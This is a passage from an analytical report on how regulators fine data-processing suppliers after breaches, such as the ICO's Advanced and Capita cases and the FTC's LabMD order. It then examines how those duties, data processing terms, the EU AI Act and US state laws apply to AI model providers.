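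This objection is convincing against an order that carries heavy penalties. The American court was reviewing a command about LabMD's future conduct, and the company needed to know in advance what would count as obeying it. The objection is weaker against Article 32 of the GDPR, because the ICO has to explain in each penalty notice which measures were missing and why the supplier should have had them.

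The FTC said in early 2020 that it had made its orders more specific, partly in response to *LabMD*. In 2019, for example, it settled with DealerBuilt, whose software held car dealers' customer records, after an employee had connected a storage device to the company's network without securing it. The order required particular safeguards, such as encrypting Social Security numbers and controlling which devices could connect to the network.

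Blackbaud's order keeps the general duty to run a comprehensive programme and adds the specific requirements. If Blackbaud neglected one of those requirements, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward case. It would have more trouble relying on the general duty alone, at least in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where *LabMD* binds the federal trial courts. Companies that consent to an order normally give up their right to challenge it, so judges have had few chances to decide how specific an order must be.

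Specific requirements also go out of date. Blackbaud's order will last until 2044, and a list of good security measures written 20 years before the order would not have required multi-factor authentication. Some FTC orders therefore let a company replace a named measure with an equivalent one if its head of security approves the change in writing. That keeps the order usable, but it also allows a little of the argument between experts that the court in *LabMD* wanted to avoid.

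## Whether fines make suppliers more secure

A fine comes too late to protect the people whose data a supplier has lost, so its main purpose is to make that supplier improve its security and others improve theirs before they are attacked. For that to work, suppliers must believe that a regulator may well catch them, and the fine must exceed what they save by neglecting security. Other suppliers must also learn what the fined company did wrong while they still have time to fix the same problem.

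### The odds of a fine

British companies have had little reason to expect a fine after an attack. According to Allnutt and Maslowska's *Who's afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, companies had reported over 3,500 ransomware incidents to the ICO under the GDPR when Advanced's fine was still provisional, and only two had led to fines. Advanced's was one of the two. A chance of about one in 1,750 of a £3.08 million fine adds only about £1,760 to the expected cost of an attack.

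That average understates the risk for a large supplier, because the ICO is much more likely to investigate an outage that disrupts the NHS than an attack on a small shop. But Allnutt and Maslowska, two DAC Beachcroft lawyers, also wrote that the fined cases were not very different from others that the ICO had not fined. If so, a supplier could reasonably attribute a competitor's fine to bad luck.

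Private suppliers may since have become more likely to face enforcement action. Slaughter and May's *Cyber enforcement* (2026) reports that the ICO took less enforcement action in 2025 than in 2024, but directed a much higher proportion of it at private organisations and focused heavily on security.

European regulators received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%, while total GDPR fines stayed at about €1.2 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026). New notification laws, which DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) lists among the likely causes of the increase, may have led companies to report more, so the increase doesn't prove that fines fail to deter.

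### Fines compared with recovery costs

Advanced's fine added about 15% to its recovery costs of more than £21 million. If the risk of a £21 million loss did not persuade the company to switch on multi-factor authentication, the risk of a £24 million loss probably wouldn't have either.

The fine was probably much more than Advanced had saved. The ICO thought the company had saved some money through its weak security, but not a significant amount. Capita may have saved more, since the ICO accepted that separating its administrator accounts would not have been cheap. The ICO did not publish an estimate of either company's savings.

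A fine makes more difference when a thief copies data without stopping a service. Mobius probably had little to rebuild after Deezer's data leaked from an old test copy, so without the CNIL's €1 million fine, the leak might have cost it fairly little. The threat of ransomware gives a supplier a strong financial reason to protect its own operations, but the supplier has less reason to protect data whose loss would mainly hurt other people.

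### The delay between attack and fine

The ICO fined Advanced in March 2025, almost 32 months after the attack. It took about 30 months to fine Capita. The attacker entered Capita's network in March 2023, two years before the ICO published its findings on Advanced, so Capita could not have learned from them.

John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, told a conference in October 2024 that enforcement files used to reach him four, five or more years after the events, which he called "not good enough". The Swedish regulator took only about a year on each of its cases against Sportadmin and Miljödata. Some delay is worthwhile, because a company needs time to answer the accusations, and Advanced's answers helped to halve its fine. But a regulator could publish the technical lessons long before it sets the fine.

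Even the final notices leave out useful details. The ICO argued that fining Capita would be particularly effective in deterring other organisations, because the public did not yet know how the attacker had moved through Capita's network. The notice does explain how the attacker did this. It also reports that Capita doubled the number of analysts who handle security alerts, but the ICO removed the actual numbers, so another supplier can't tell from the notice how many analysts would be enough.

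Both companies made improvements well before they were fined. By February 2024, Advanced had told the ICO about considerable changes to its systems and had hired a new head of security and a new technology chief. Capita had doubled its number of analysts by March 2024 and introduced separate tiers of administrator accounts.

An outside report that month found "significant improvements" at Capita but rated its security well below that of similar companies and below its own targets. The ICO cited the report when it rejected Capita's claim that it had already taken every reasonable step and needed no further deterrent. The report supports the ICO on that point, because even a major attack had not brought Capita up to the level of similar companies within a year. But it came 18 months before the fine, so it can't show whether the fine made Capita finish the work.

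### Breaches before and after US suppliers became liable

American health care offers the closest thing to a test of supplier liability. A 2013 federal rule made "business associates", the suppliers that handle patient data, directly liable, while hospitals and insurers were already liable. Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) compared the two groups and concluded that the rule had prevented 180 breaches at suppliers, which could have affected nearly 18 million people.

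Their figures leave room for doubt. *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, a version of the study with data up to January 2017, reports that suppliers averaged 3.57 large breaches a month before the rule and 2.84 after it, a fall small enough to be due to chance. The comparison group's average rose from 13.27 to 22.57, and the researchers attributed the difference between the two changes, about 10 breaches a month, to the rule.

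This estimate assumes that without the rule, suppliers would have had about nine more breaches a month, as the comparison group did, more than tripling their total. If suppliers' breaches had instead grown by the same percentage as the comparison group's, 70%, the estimated effect would be only about three breaches a month.

A newer study, *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026), is less encouraging. It covers 6,612 breaches that each affected at least 500 people. Suppliers were involved in 22.1% of the breaches in 2009–2013 and 20.9% in 2014–2019, so their share barely changed after they became liable. It then rose to 36.6% in 2020–2025.

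Yaraghi and Gopal seem to have counted only breaches that suppliers reported themselves, whereas Ignatovski also included breaches that a hospital or insurer reported as involving a supplier. The wider count is better for testing whether fines make suppliers more secure, because hospitals often report their suppliers' breaches. Based on Ignatovski's yearly figures, breaches that involved suppliers and breaches that did not both rose by 48% between 2010–2012 and 2014–2016.

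Even this count is incomplete. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) argues that researchers should treat a supplier's breach as several events, one at the supplier and one at each affected client, because a single entry understates the damage.

*Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* compared states whose privacy laws were stricter than the federal one with other states. The change in the number of people affected per breach after the 2013 rule did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the rule applied to suppliers in every state, so this comparison provides little evidence about supplier liability.

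Liability may have helped despite Ignatovski's figures. Hospitals moved more records to outside companies after 2019, and ransomware gangs targeted those companies, so suppliers' share might have risen even further without the rule. The penalties were also mostly modest and often came years late, so the American record is a poor guide to what larger and quicker fines could do.

### Security spending and breaches under the GDPR

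British evidence suggests stronger fining powers lead companies to hire security staff. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, used more than 5,000 ICO actions to identify the industries most exposed to enforcement. They then compared job advertisements in more and less exposed industries within 228 local labour markets.

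After a 2015 reform made some fines easier to impose, the share of job advertisements asking for security skills rose by 26% in the more exposed industries, relative to the others. In 2019 and 2020, after the GDPR raised the maximum fine, the increase reached 52%. The increase was largest among companies that used a lot of data and had plenty of cash.

The result for the GDPR is more convincing than the one for the 2015 reform. That reform changed the rules on electronic communications, under which the ICO mostly fines companies for unlawful marketing and spam calls, and it's not obvious why that would make a company hire security staff. Some companies may instead have been preparing for the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016. Job advertisements also show only that a company wants security staff, not that it has become harder to attack.

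Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto studied 1,013 American companies and found that those subject to the GDPR invested more in data protection and had about 10 fewer breaches a year than they otherwise would have, according to the University of East Anglia. But the comparison companies were in health care, banking and insurance. Reported health breaches in the US rose from 369 in 2018 to 511 in 2019, so part of the apparent effect may be due to rising breaches in the comparison group.

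*Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), by CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, estimates that the law has saved between €585 million and €1.4 billion in the EU by reducing identity theft. That estimate covers only the effect of the duty to tell people about breaches, not fines or the Article 32 standard.

The CNIL also cites a survey in which the share of French companies that had updated their security policies in the past year rose from 14.2% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2019. It fell to 12.1% in 2022, so the survey is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

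None of these British and European findings separates suppliers from their customers. Researchers have studied GDPR fines extensively, but the work described in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) mainly compares the amounts in different countries or tries to predict them. None of the studies here tests the most important part of this question, which is whether other suppliers improve their security after a regulator fines one of them.

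### Investors and customers as a deterrent

Publicity could hurt a supplier even without a fine. The CNIL reports that share prices usually fall only slightly after a breach, but sometimes fall a lot when the media cover it. Motoki and Pinto examined 62 breaches and found that, once the GDPR applied, companies subject to it lost up to 5.3% more of their share value than others in the five days around the announcement.

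The fine itself can also lower a supplier's share price. *GDPR* (2024), a study of workers' views of the regulation, cites research in which share prices fell by around 1% within three days, a loss far larger than the fine. Whether such losses last is debatable, and they matter only to suppliers with publicly traded shares.

Laws that require companies to disclose breaches rely partly on customers leaving the breached companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether this happened at Home Depot, an American chain, after criminals used a supplier's login to steal 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a branch of the chain's main competitor with 114 stores farther away. Over 20 weeks, they found no sign that the first group lost sales once the breach became public.

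The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%, but the estimate for store visits is more precise and also shows no decline. Customers of technology suppliers may behave differently. A hospital has more at stake than a hardware store's customer, but it can't change its records system as easily as a shopper can change stores.

Disclosure may still do some good. The CNIL cites two studies in which notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% and 2.5%. In Europe, such an effect would be hard to attribute to disclosure alone, because the GDPR also introduced high fines, as *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) points out.

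### Capita's arguments against its fine

The ICO fined Capita for its own failings, such as its slow response to a serious alert. Capita had told the ICO that a fine was particularly unfair because it was the victim of a criminal attack from Russia. That argument is weak, because Article 32 requires security largely because of criminals. A stronger argument is that an equally careless competitor escapes a fine if nobody attacks it. That is unfair, but it is a reason to inspect the competitor rather than to excuse Capita.

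Capita also warned that fines would discourage large outsourcing companies from handling personal data at scale. The ICO replied that any such risk was probably remote. It added that enforcement builds public trust in digital services and protects companies that pay for proper security from competitors that don't.

The ICO was right about Capita, whose fine was 0.58% of its turnover, but it dismissed the wider risk too quickly. Koutroumpis and colleagues estimate that, in the most exposed industries, tougher enforcement reduced the rate at which new companies entered by up to 12% and raised the rate at which companies left by up to 13%. If those estimates are right, tougher enforcement threatens small and new suppliers more than Capita, which might even gain from having fewer competitors.

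Finally, Capita said suppliers would pass the cost on to customers such as government departments. The ICO gave this the same general answer. A fined supplier can't easily raise its prices when it is bidding against competitors that haven't been fined. But if every supplier spends more on security, prices will probably rise. Customers such as pension schemes should expect to pay something for better protection, because a low price is poor value if the supplier achieves it by having nobody watch the alerts.

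### Fining the company that can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a supplier stores records for 100 hospitals. A breach would cost the supplier £2 million and the hospitals and their patients a combined £8 million. For £200,000 a year, the supplier could add a login check that cuts the annual chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. Each hospital could get similar protection by encrypting its own records for £10,000 a year, or £1 million a year for all 100.

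The login check would prevent an average of £400,000 of damage a year, twice what it costs. But the supplier would bear only £80,000 of that damage, so it has no financial reason to buy the check. Fining the hospitals instead would push them towards a solution that costs five times as much.

A £3 million fine after every breach would raise the supplier's loss from £2 million to £5 million. The check would then save the supplier an average of £200,000 a year, just enough to cover its cost. If the regulator fined the supplier after only one breach in ten, the fine would have to be £30 million to have the same effect.

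The hospitals could in theory pay the supplier £2,000 each to install the check, but they would first have to organise themselves and then trust the supplier to do it. The CNIL similarly argues that suppliers in general may neglect security because their customers bear most of the damage and can't be sure how secure a supplier is.

The CNIL concludes that companies probably spend 20% to 66% too little on security. It bases these figures on a model by the economists Gordon and Loeb, not on companies' accounts. Under this model, a company that would lose €400,000 in a breach should spend €60,000 on security to serve its own interests best. If the breach would cost other people another €400,000, the best amount for society is about €126,000.

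The supplier isn't always the party that can prevent a breach at the lowest cost. McDonald's could have replaced its employees' identity numbers before sending them to 24/7 Communication, and only McDonald's could have made that decision. The principle also supports liability in general, not just fines. Compensation claims could give the supplier in the example the same incentive if enough patients sued.

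*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) simulates a market in which buyers of data share liability with sellers. It argues that this gives buyers a strong reason to protect the data, and compares these buyers with business associates. A simulation can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether real companies would respond that way.

### Insurance, certification and procurement

An insurer can ask whether a supplier uses multi-factor authentication before selling it a policy, and charge more if it doesn't. That puts pressure on the supplier years before any fine would. Demand for insurance depends partly on fines, though. Tom Draper of the cyber insurer Coalition told Allnutt and Maslowska that the GDPR's fines drove up enquiries about cover, even though policies could pay them only in certain circumstances. A supplier that never had to pay for harm to others would insure only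 against its own losses. If an insurer paid the fine, the supplier would have less reason to be careful, unless its premium rose enough to make up for it.

Certification can spare customers from auditing a supplier themselves. But the ICO listed the security standard ISO 27001 among those Capita had not followed, even though Capita is accredited under it. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) concludes that certificates and questionnaires reduce the gap between what a supplier knows and what its customer knows, but don't close it. It recommends closer checks where the data are more sensitive or the service more critical. Standards also need enforcement of their own, as *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) argues in its study of the payment-card industry's security rules.

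Procurement rules look like the best alternative to fines for large public customers. The NHS could refuse to buy any system that allows remote access with only a password, and demand recent security scanning reports before signing a contract. Every bidder would have to meet the standard before receiving patient data, and would include the cost of doing so in its bid rather than paying a fine three years later.

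Customers can press a supplier on security most effectively before the contract begins. Once a hospital depends on a supplier's system, its threat to leave is not very credible, and a small care provider may never have had the bargaining power to set terms. Those customers still need a regulator that can fine the supplier, because they can't easily punish it themselves.

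## The duties that already bind AI model providers

When a hospital sends patients' records to an AI model under a business contract, the model provider is its supplier, and the law on suppliers applies to the provider directly. In Europe and Britain, a provider that receives the records is at least a processor, so it has a duty under Article 32 to keep them secure. In the United States, it is usually a business associate. The EU and several American states have also passed AI laws, but these mostly address dangerous or unreliable models and do little to stop leaks of customers' data.

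### What model providers promise business customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept the role of processor in their standard business terms. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, makes OpenAI a processor if its customer is the controller, and a sub-processor if its customer is itself a processor, like the software company that serves the hospital. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes Anthropic the customer's processor, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* does the same for Google. All three companies agree to follow the customer's instructions.

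At least one regulator also describes its own AI suppliers as processors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, lets its staff use a European Commission tool called GPT@EC. The EDPS's *Data protection notice* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and the French developer Mistral AI among the tool's processors.

When a customer uses a model through another company's platform, the platform's terms apply instead of the developer's, according to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*. If the platform runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never receive the data, in which case the developer would not be a processor for that customer.

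The companies' terms differ most on deadlines.

| Company | Telling the customer of a breach | Deleting data after the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours | Within 30 days, with three exceptions |
| OpenAI | Without undue delay | On the customer's instruction, with no stated deadline |
| Google Cloud | Promptly and without undue delay | Within 180 days, after a recovery period of up to 30 days |

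Only Anthropic sets a fixed deadline for reporting a breach. In the hospital example, though, Anthropic would tell the software company, which would then have to tell the hospital. The hospital's 72 hours to notify the ICO would start only when the hospital found out.

Anthropic may keep data after the contract ends if the law requires it, or if it needs the data to resolve a dispute with the customer or "to combat harmful use of the Services". Article 28 of the GDPR allows only the first of these reasons. Anthropic has a good reason to keep evidence that someone used its model to plan an attack, but doing so serves its own purposes more than the hospital's. If it kept patients' records for this reason, a regulator might well treat it as a controller for that copy. It would still be in a better position than Mobius, whose contract with Deezer gave it no right to the data.

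A European hospital should also check how the contract describes its data. Anthropic's standard terms list "None" under special categories of data, which include health data. OpenAI's terms state that nobody intends to transfer sensitive data, though users may include some unexpectedly. If a hospital accepted either document unchanged and then sent discharge notes, its contract would misdescribe the type of data, which Article 28 requires it to specify. Regulators have penalised both customers, such as Lazio, and suppliers, such as Dedalus, for inadequate contracts.

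Under Anthropic's and Google's terms, the customer agrees that the provider's security measures are appropriate to the risk. This clause could help the provider if the customer sued it, but it probably wouldn't persuade a regulator. The ICO and its Polish counterpart have refused to let a contract reduce a supplier's legal duties.

Anthropic promises multi-factor authentication on all access to systems that process customers' data, real-time monitoring of its computers, yearly penetration tests by outsiders, and prompt removal of privileged access when employees leave. Regulators faulted Advanced, Miljödata and Illuminate for each lacking one of these measures. In Capita's case, the ICO thought a broken promise about security made the infringement more serious, so a detailed list like Anthropic's could count against a provider that doesn't follow it.

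### Health-data agreements in the United States

An American hospital needs a business associate agreement before it sends patient data to a supplier. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) prohibits customers without this agreement from using its services with patient data. OpenAI offers the agreement for its API and some versions of ChatGPT, but not for ChatGPT Business.

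A November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* makes OpenAI either a business associate or a subcontractor of one, and commits it to following HIPAA's Security Rule where it applies. Google Cloud takes on the same roles and promises to implement all the rule's requirements for electronic patient data. HHS could therefore penalise either company for a missing risk analysis, as it has penalised much smaller suppliers.

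The OpenAI addendum caps the company's total liability under it at the greater of $1 million or three times what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A hospital group that paid $100,000 a year and lost data on two million patients could recover at most 50 cents per patient. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for diagnoses, treatment and the accuracy of the model's answers. The customer must test the answers for accuracy and let only qualified staff use them. These terms divide the cost between OpenAI and the hospital, but they don't limit HHS's enforcement powers against either.

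For hospitals on a suitably configured enterprise plan, Anthropic's agreement covers chat, voice and web search. It excludes data that staff send to other companies through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. With the right settings, the agreement covers the programming tool Claude Code when an employee runs it in a terminal window, but not through an extension to the code editor VS Code.

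Some excluded features work without an administrator turning them on. The hospital must then rely on its staff to keep patient data out of them, and the Metropolitan Police's experience with Auror suggests that reminders and training may not be enough.

HIPAA may still bind a provider beyond the limits of its agreement, because a company's status under the law depends on what it does with patient data. In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, HHS took the view that a company that stores such data for a hospital is a business associate even without a signed agreement. No published HHS settlement appears to apply this view to a model provider.

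### When a model provider becomes a controller

A company can't choose its role under the GDPR by writing it into a contract. In August 2024 the ICO consulted on how to assign these roles when one company develops a generative AI model and another uses it. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* gives an example with a "closed-access" model, which customers can use but can't inspect or fundamentally change.

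The developer in the example is the controller when it collects training data and builds the model. It may then fine-tune a copy for a business customer by training it further on that customer's data. If the customer has real influence over the main decisions, the developer is a processor for the fine-tuning. Otherwise, the two are joint controllers and share responsibility for the decisions. The ICO applies the same test when the developer runs the finished model for the customer. If the developer wants to train its next general model on what people type into the customer's version, it becomes a separate controller and needs the customer's agreement.

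The rule on training is the clearest of these duties. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on business customers' content. According to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, some respondents argued that a developer could use customers' data to improve its models and remain a processor, because the customers would benefit. The ICO rejected this argument, and the CNIL later rejected Mobius's version of it. The CNIL also considers that a provider may be a controller if it starts developing an AI system and selects the training data on its own account.

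The ICO thinks the developer of a closed-access model is unlikely to be a mere processor, even when it only answers a customer's requests. The developer's earlier choices about training data, design and safeguards partly determine how the model handles the customer's data, so the ICO considers joint control likely. The ICO received 16 responses and kept its position, although the technology companies and trade bodies that responded mostly disagreed.

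If the ICO is right, the three companies' standard contracts name the wrong role for much of their business. But its argument seems too broad, because it would also apply to Advanced, which the ICO fined as a processor. Advanced decided how its software stored and displayed patients' records, and its customers couldn't rewrite the program. The ICO's general guidance also allows processors to make technical decisions.

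An AI model differs from ordinary software in that a customer can't easily find out how the training data have affected it, and the developer may be unable to guarantee how it will behave. That is a good reason to make the developer explain more. The ICO accepts that a developer may be a processor if it gives customers enough information to check that the processing is lawful. A developer that documents its model well and never trains it on customers' data would have a strong claim to processor status.

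The dispute affects fines, compensation and breach reporting more than security duties, because Article 32 binds controllers and processors alike. A group with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £200 million for weak security as a processor, and up to £400 million as a joint controller. A joint controller would also share the duty to notify the ICO of breaches, and a patient could claim compensation from it more easily.

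The AI Act's terms don't settle the question either. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the EDPS's guidance for EU institutions, explains that "provider" and "deployer" do not correspond to "controller" and "processor". A model provider therefore has to work out its role under each law separately.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence and often use other companies' tools, will make this harder. The ICO's *Tech futures* lists the allocation of these roles as one of the new risks of agents. In May the ICO (2026) announced that it would work on a code of practice for AI and separate guidance on agents in 2026/27.

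### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest security rules to high-risk AI systems. In health and finance, these include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, assesses people's creditworthiness, or prices life and health insurance for individuals. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs outside approval before sale. A program that only drafts discharge letters would probably not be high-risk unless it was also a medical device.

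Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. It is more specific about attacks on AI than Article 32 of the GDPR. Where appropriate, the system must have measures against people who corrupt its training data, tamper with ready-made components, craft inputs that make it err, or try to extract confidential information. The duty falls on the provider of the whole system, which in the hospital example is the software company. The model provider has this duty only if it sells a high-risk system of its own.

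Under Article 25, another company in the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to rank emergency patients could therefore take on all the provider's duties without meaning to. The chatbot's original provider would have to give the hospital the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. OpenAI's 2024 health terms include wording of this kind, stating that its services are not intended for use as a medical device.

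Article 25 also requires any supplier of a component of a high-risk system, such as a model, to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. This could be very useful to a small software company, which has little bargaining power against a large developer. However, Article 99, which sets most of the Act's fines, does not list this duty. A model provider that refused to cooperate would risk a fine only if national law provided for one, while the software company could be fined for the insecure system that resulted.

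Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for weak security is €10 million or 2% of turnover for a processor, and €20 million or 4% for a controller.

No authority can impose these fines yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems on sale by then will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, though systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system today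 therefore has to write the security requirements into its contract.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The explanation is the most useful of these to a software company that serves hospitals, because the provider must give it whether or not the final product is high-risk. It might also help the provider argue that it is a processor, because the ICO attaches importance to information.

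Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any large-scale risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

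That last duty protects the model, chiefly its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The duty protects customers' data only indirectly, for instance because the same login checks protect both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that specifies some of the details. Under the code, they should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

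Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026 and does not appear to have used it.

### State laws on the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

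SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If hackers took a million patients' records from a developer's servers, SB 53 would not require a report, though HIPAA and breach notification laws would.

A developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. California can therefore hold a company to its published promises, much as the ICO used Capita's own targets. But $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

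New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audits are the part of the law most like supervising a supplier, because an auditor can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. They will check how developers manage the dangers of their most powerful models, so a hospital would still need other evidence of how a developer handles patient data.

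### Financial supervisors and AI companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models, and both the EU and the UK have designated subsidiaries of theirs as critical providers to the financial sector. But the authorities chose them mainly because so many banks depend on their cloud services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to be designated in either place.

How closely supervisors can examine a model can therefore depend on how a bank buys it. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its direct supplier is a designated company, and supervisors may be able to examine that service. If it buys the same model directly from Anthropic, supervisors have to work mainly through the bank.

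This is defensible while banks use models for tasks such as summarising documents, because they could switch to a competitor's model fairly quickly. It will be harder to defend if banks let one company's agents run payments or assess loans, since replacing those agents could take months of testing.

### Enforcement over ChatGPT and other consumer services

No regulator appears to have fined a model provider for failing in its duties as a data processor for a business customer. The best-known cases concern what companies did as controllers of their own services.

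On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Regulators in South Korea and Italy acted against OpenAI, with very different results.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) in July 2023 for not reporting a data breach within 24 hours. The breach affected 687 users in the country. The commission did not penalise OpenAI for weak security, because the fault was in open-source software and was difficult to foresee. This is a rare example of a regulator accepting that a company can have a breach without having broken its security duty.

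Italy's regulator, the Garante, announced in December 2024 that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the other alleged violations, including failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, an inadequate privacy policy and a lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

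A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal alone. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, it held that Italy had no jurisdiction and did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the Irish regulator leads cross-border cases against companies based in Ireland. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach happened, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante reached its decision.

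The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law, but it also matters for business customers. Customers in the EU sign OpenAI's standard data terms with its Irish company, so the Irish regulator would normally lead a case about their data. Mobius had no EU base, so the CNIL could fine it alone. The ICO is outside the EU's one-stop shop and could still act against OpenAI.

If OpenAI held business customers' data only as a processor, the charge about notification would not apply to a breach of that data, because OpenAI would have to notify only those customers.

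Two other European cases show how broad the term "AI company" is. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, which runs the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its consumer service. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview is a supplier in the ordinary sense, since it sells police forces a tool for identifying people from photographs, but the regulator treated it as a controller because it gathered billions of photographs from the internet on its own behalf.

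### Enforcement against companies that sell AI to hospitals and schools

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, supplied generative AI to at least four large Texas hospitals, which gave it patient data in real time so that the AI could summarise each patient's condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate", its measure of serious invented content, of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

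Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it must explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or have an independent auditor support the figure. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable ways its products could cause harm.

The Pieces case is the closest precedent for a company that sells AI to hospitals, although it involved no data theft and no proven harm to a patient. The attorney general relied on a state law against deceptive trade practices, which applies to false claims about any product. Pieces might have avoided the case by publishing a less impressive number or no number at all.

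The FTC brought a similar case in November 2024 against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement included no fine, but Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Cancellations could cost a supplier that depends on multiyear contracts more than a modest fine would, and they compensate customers more directly.

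### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest model providers, broke consumer protection law. The investigation began in the summer, and the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. It sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

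The FTC has not announced any findings against either company. Both sell to businesses as well as consumers, and it is unclear from public reports which side of the business concerns the FTC more. Section 5 of the FTC Act could cover either, since the FTC has already used it against Blackbaud and Illuminate, whose customers were organisations. If the FTC concluded that a model provider had misled hospitals about how it protected patient data, it could seek a consent order like the one it obtained from Blackbaud. A case about what a chatbot told individual users would be much less informative for a hospital.

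## Which supplier standards fit AI models, and which do not

The first regulator to fine a model provider as a business customer's data processor will have to take its standards from cases about pension records, care software and marketing tools. Those cases do not make clear what a supplier must do about a model that follows a stranger's instructions or performs worse after an update.

### Four tests for carrying a standard over

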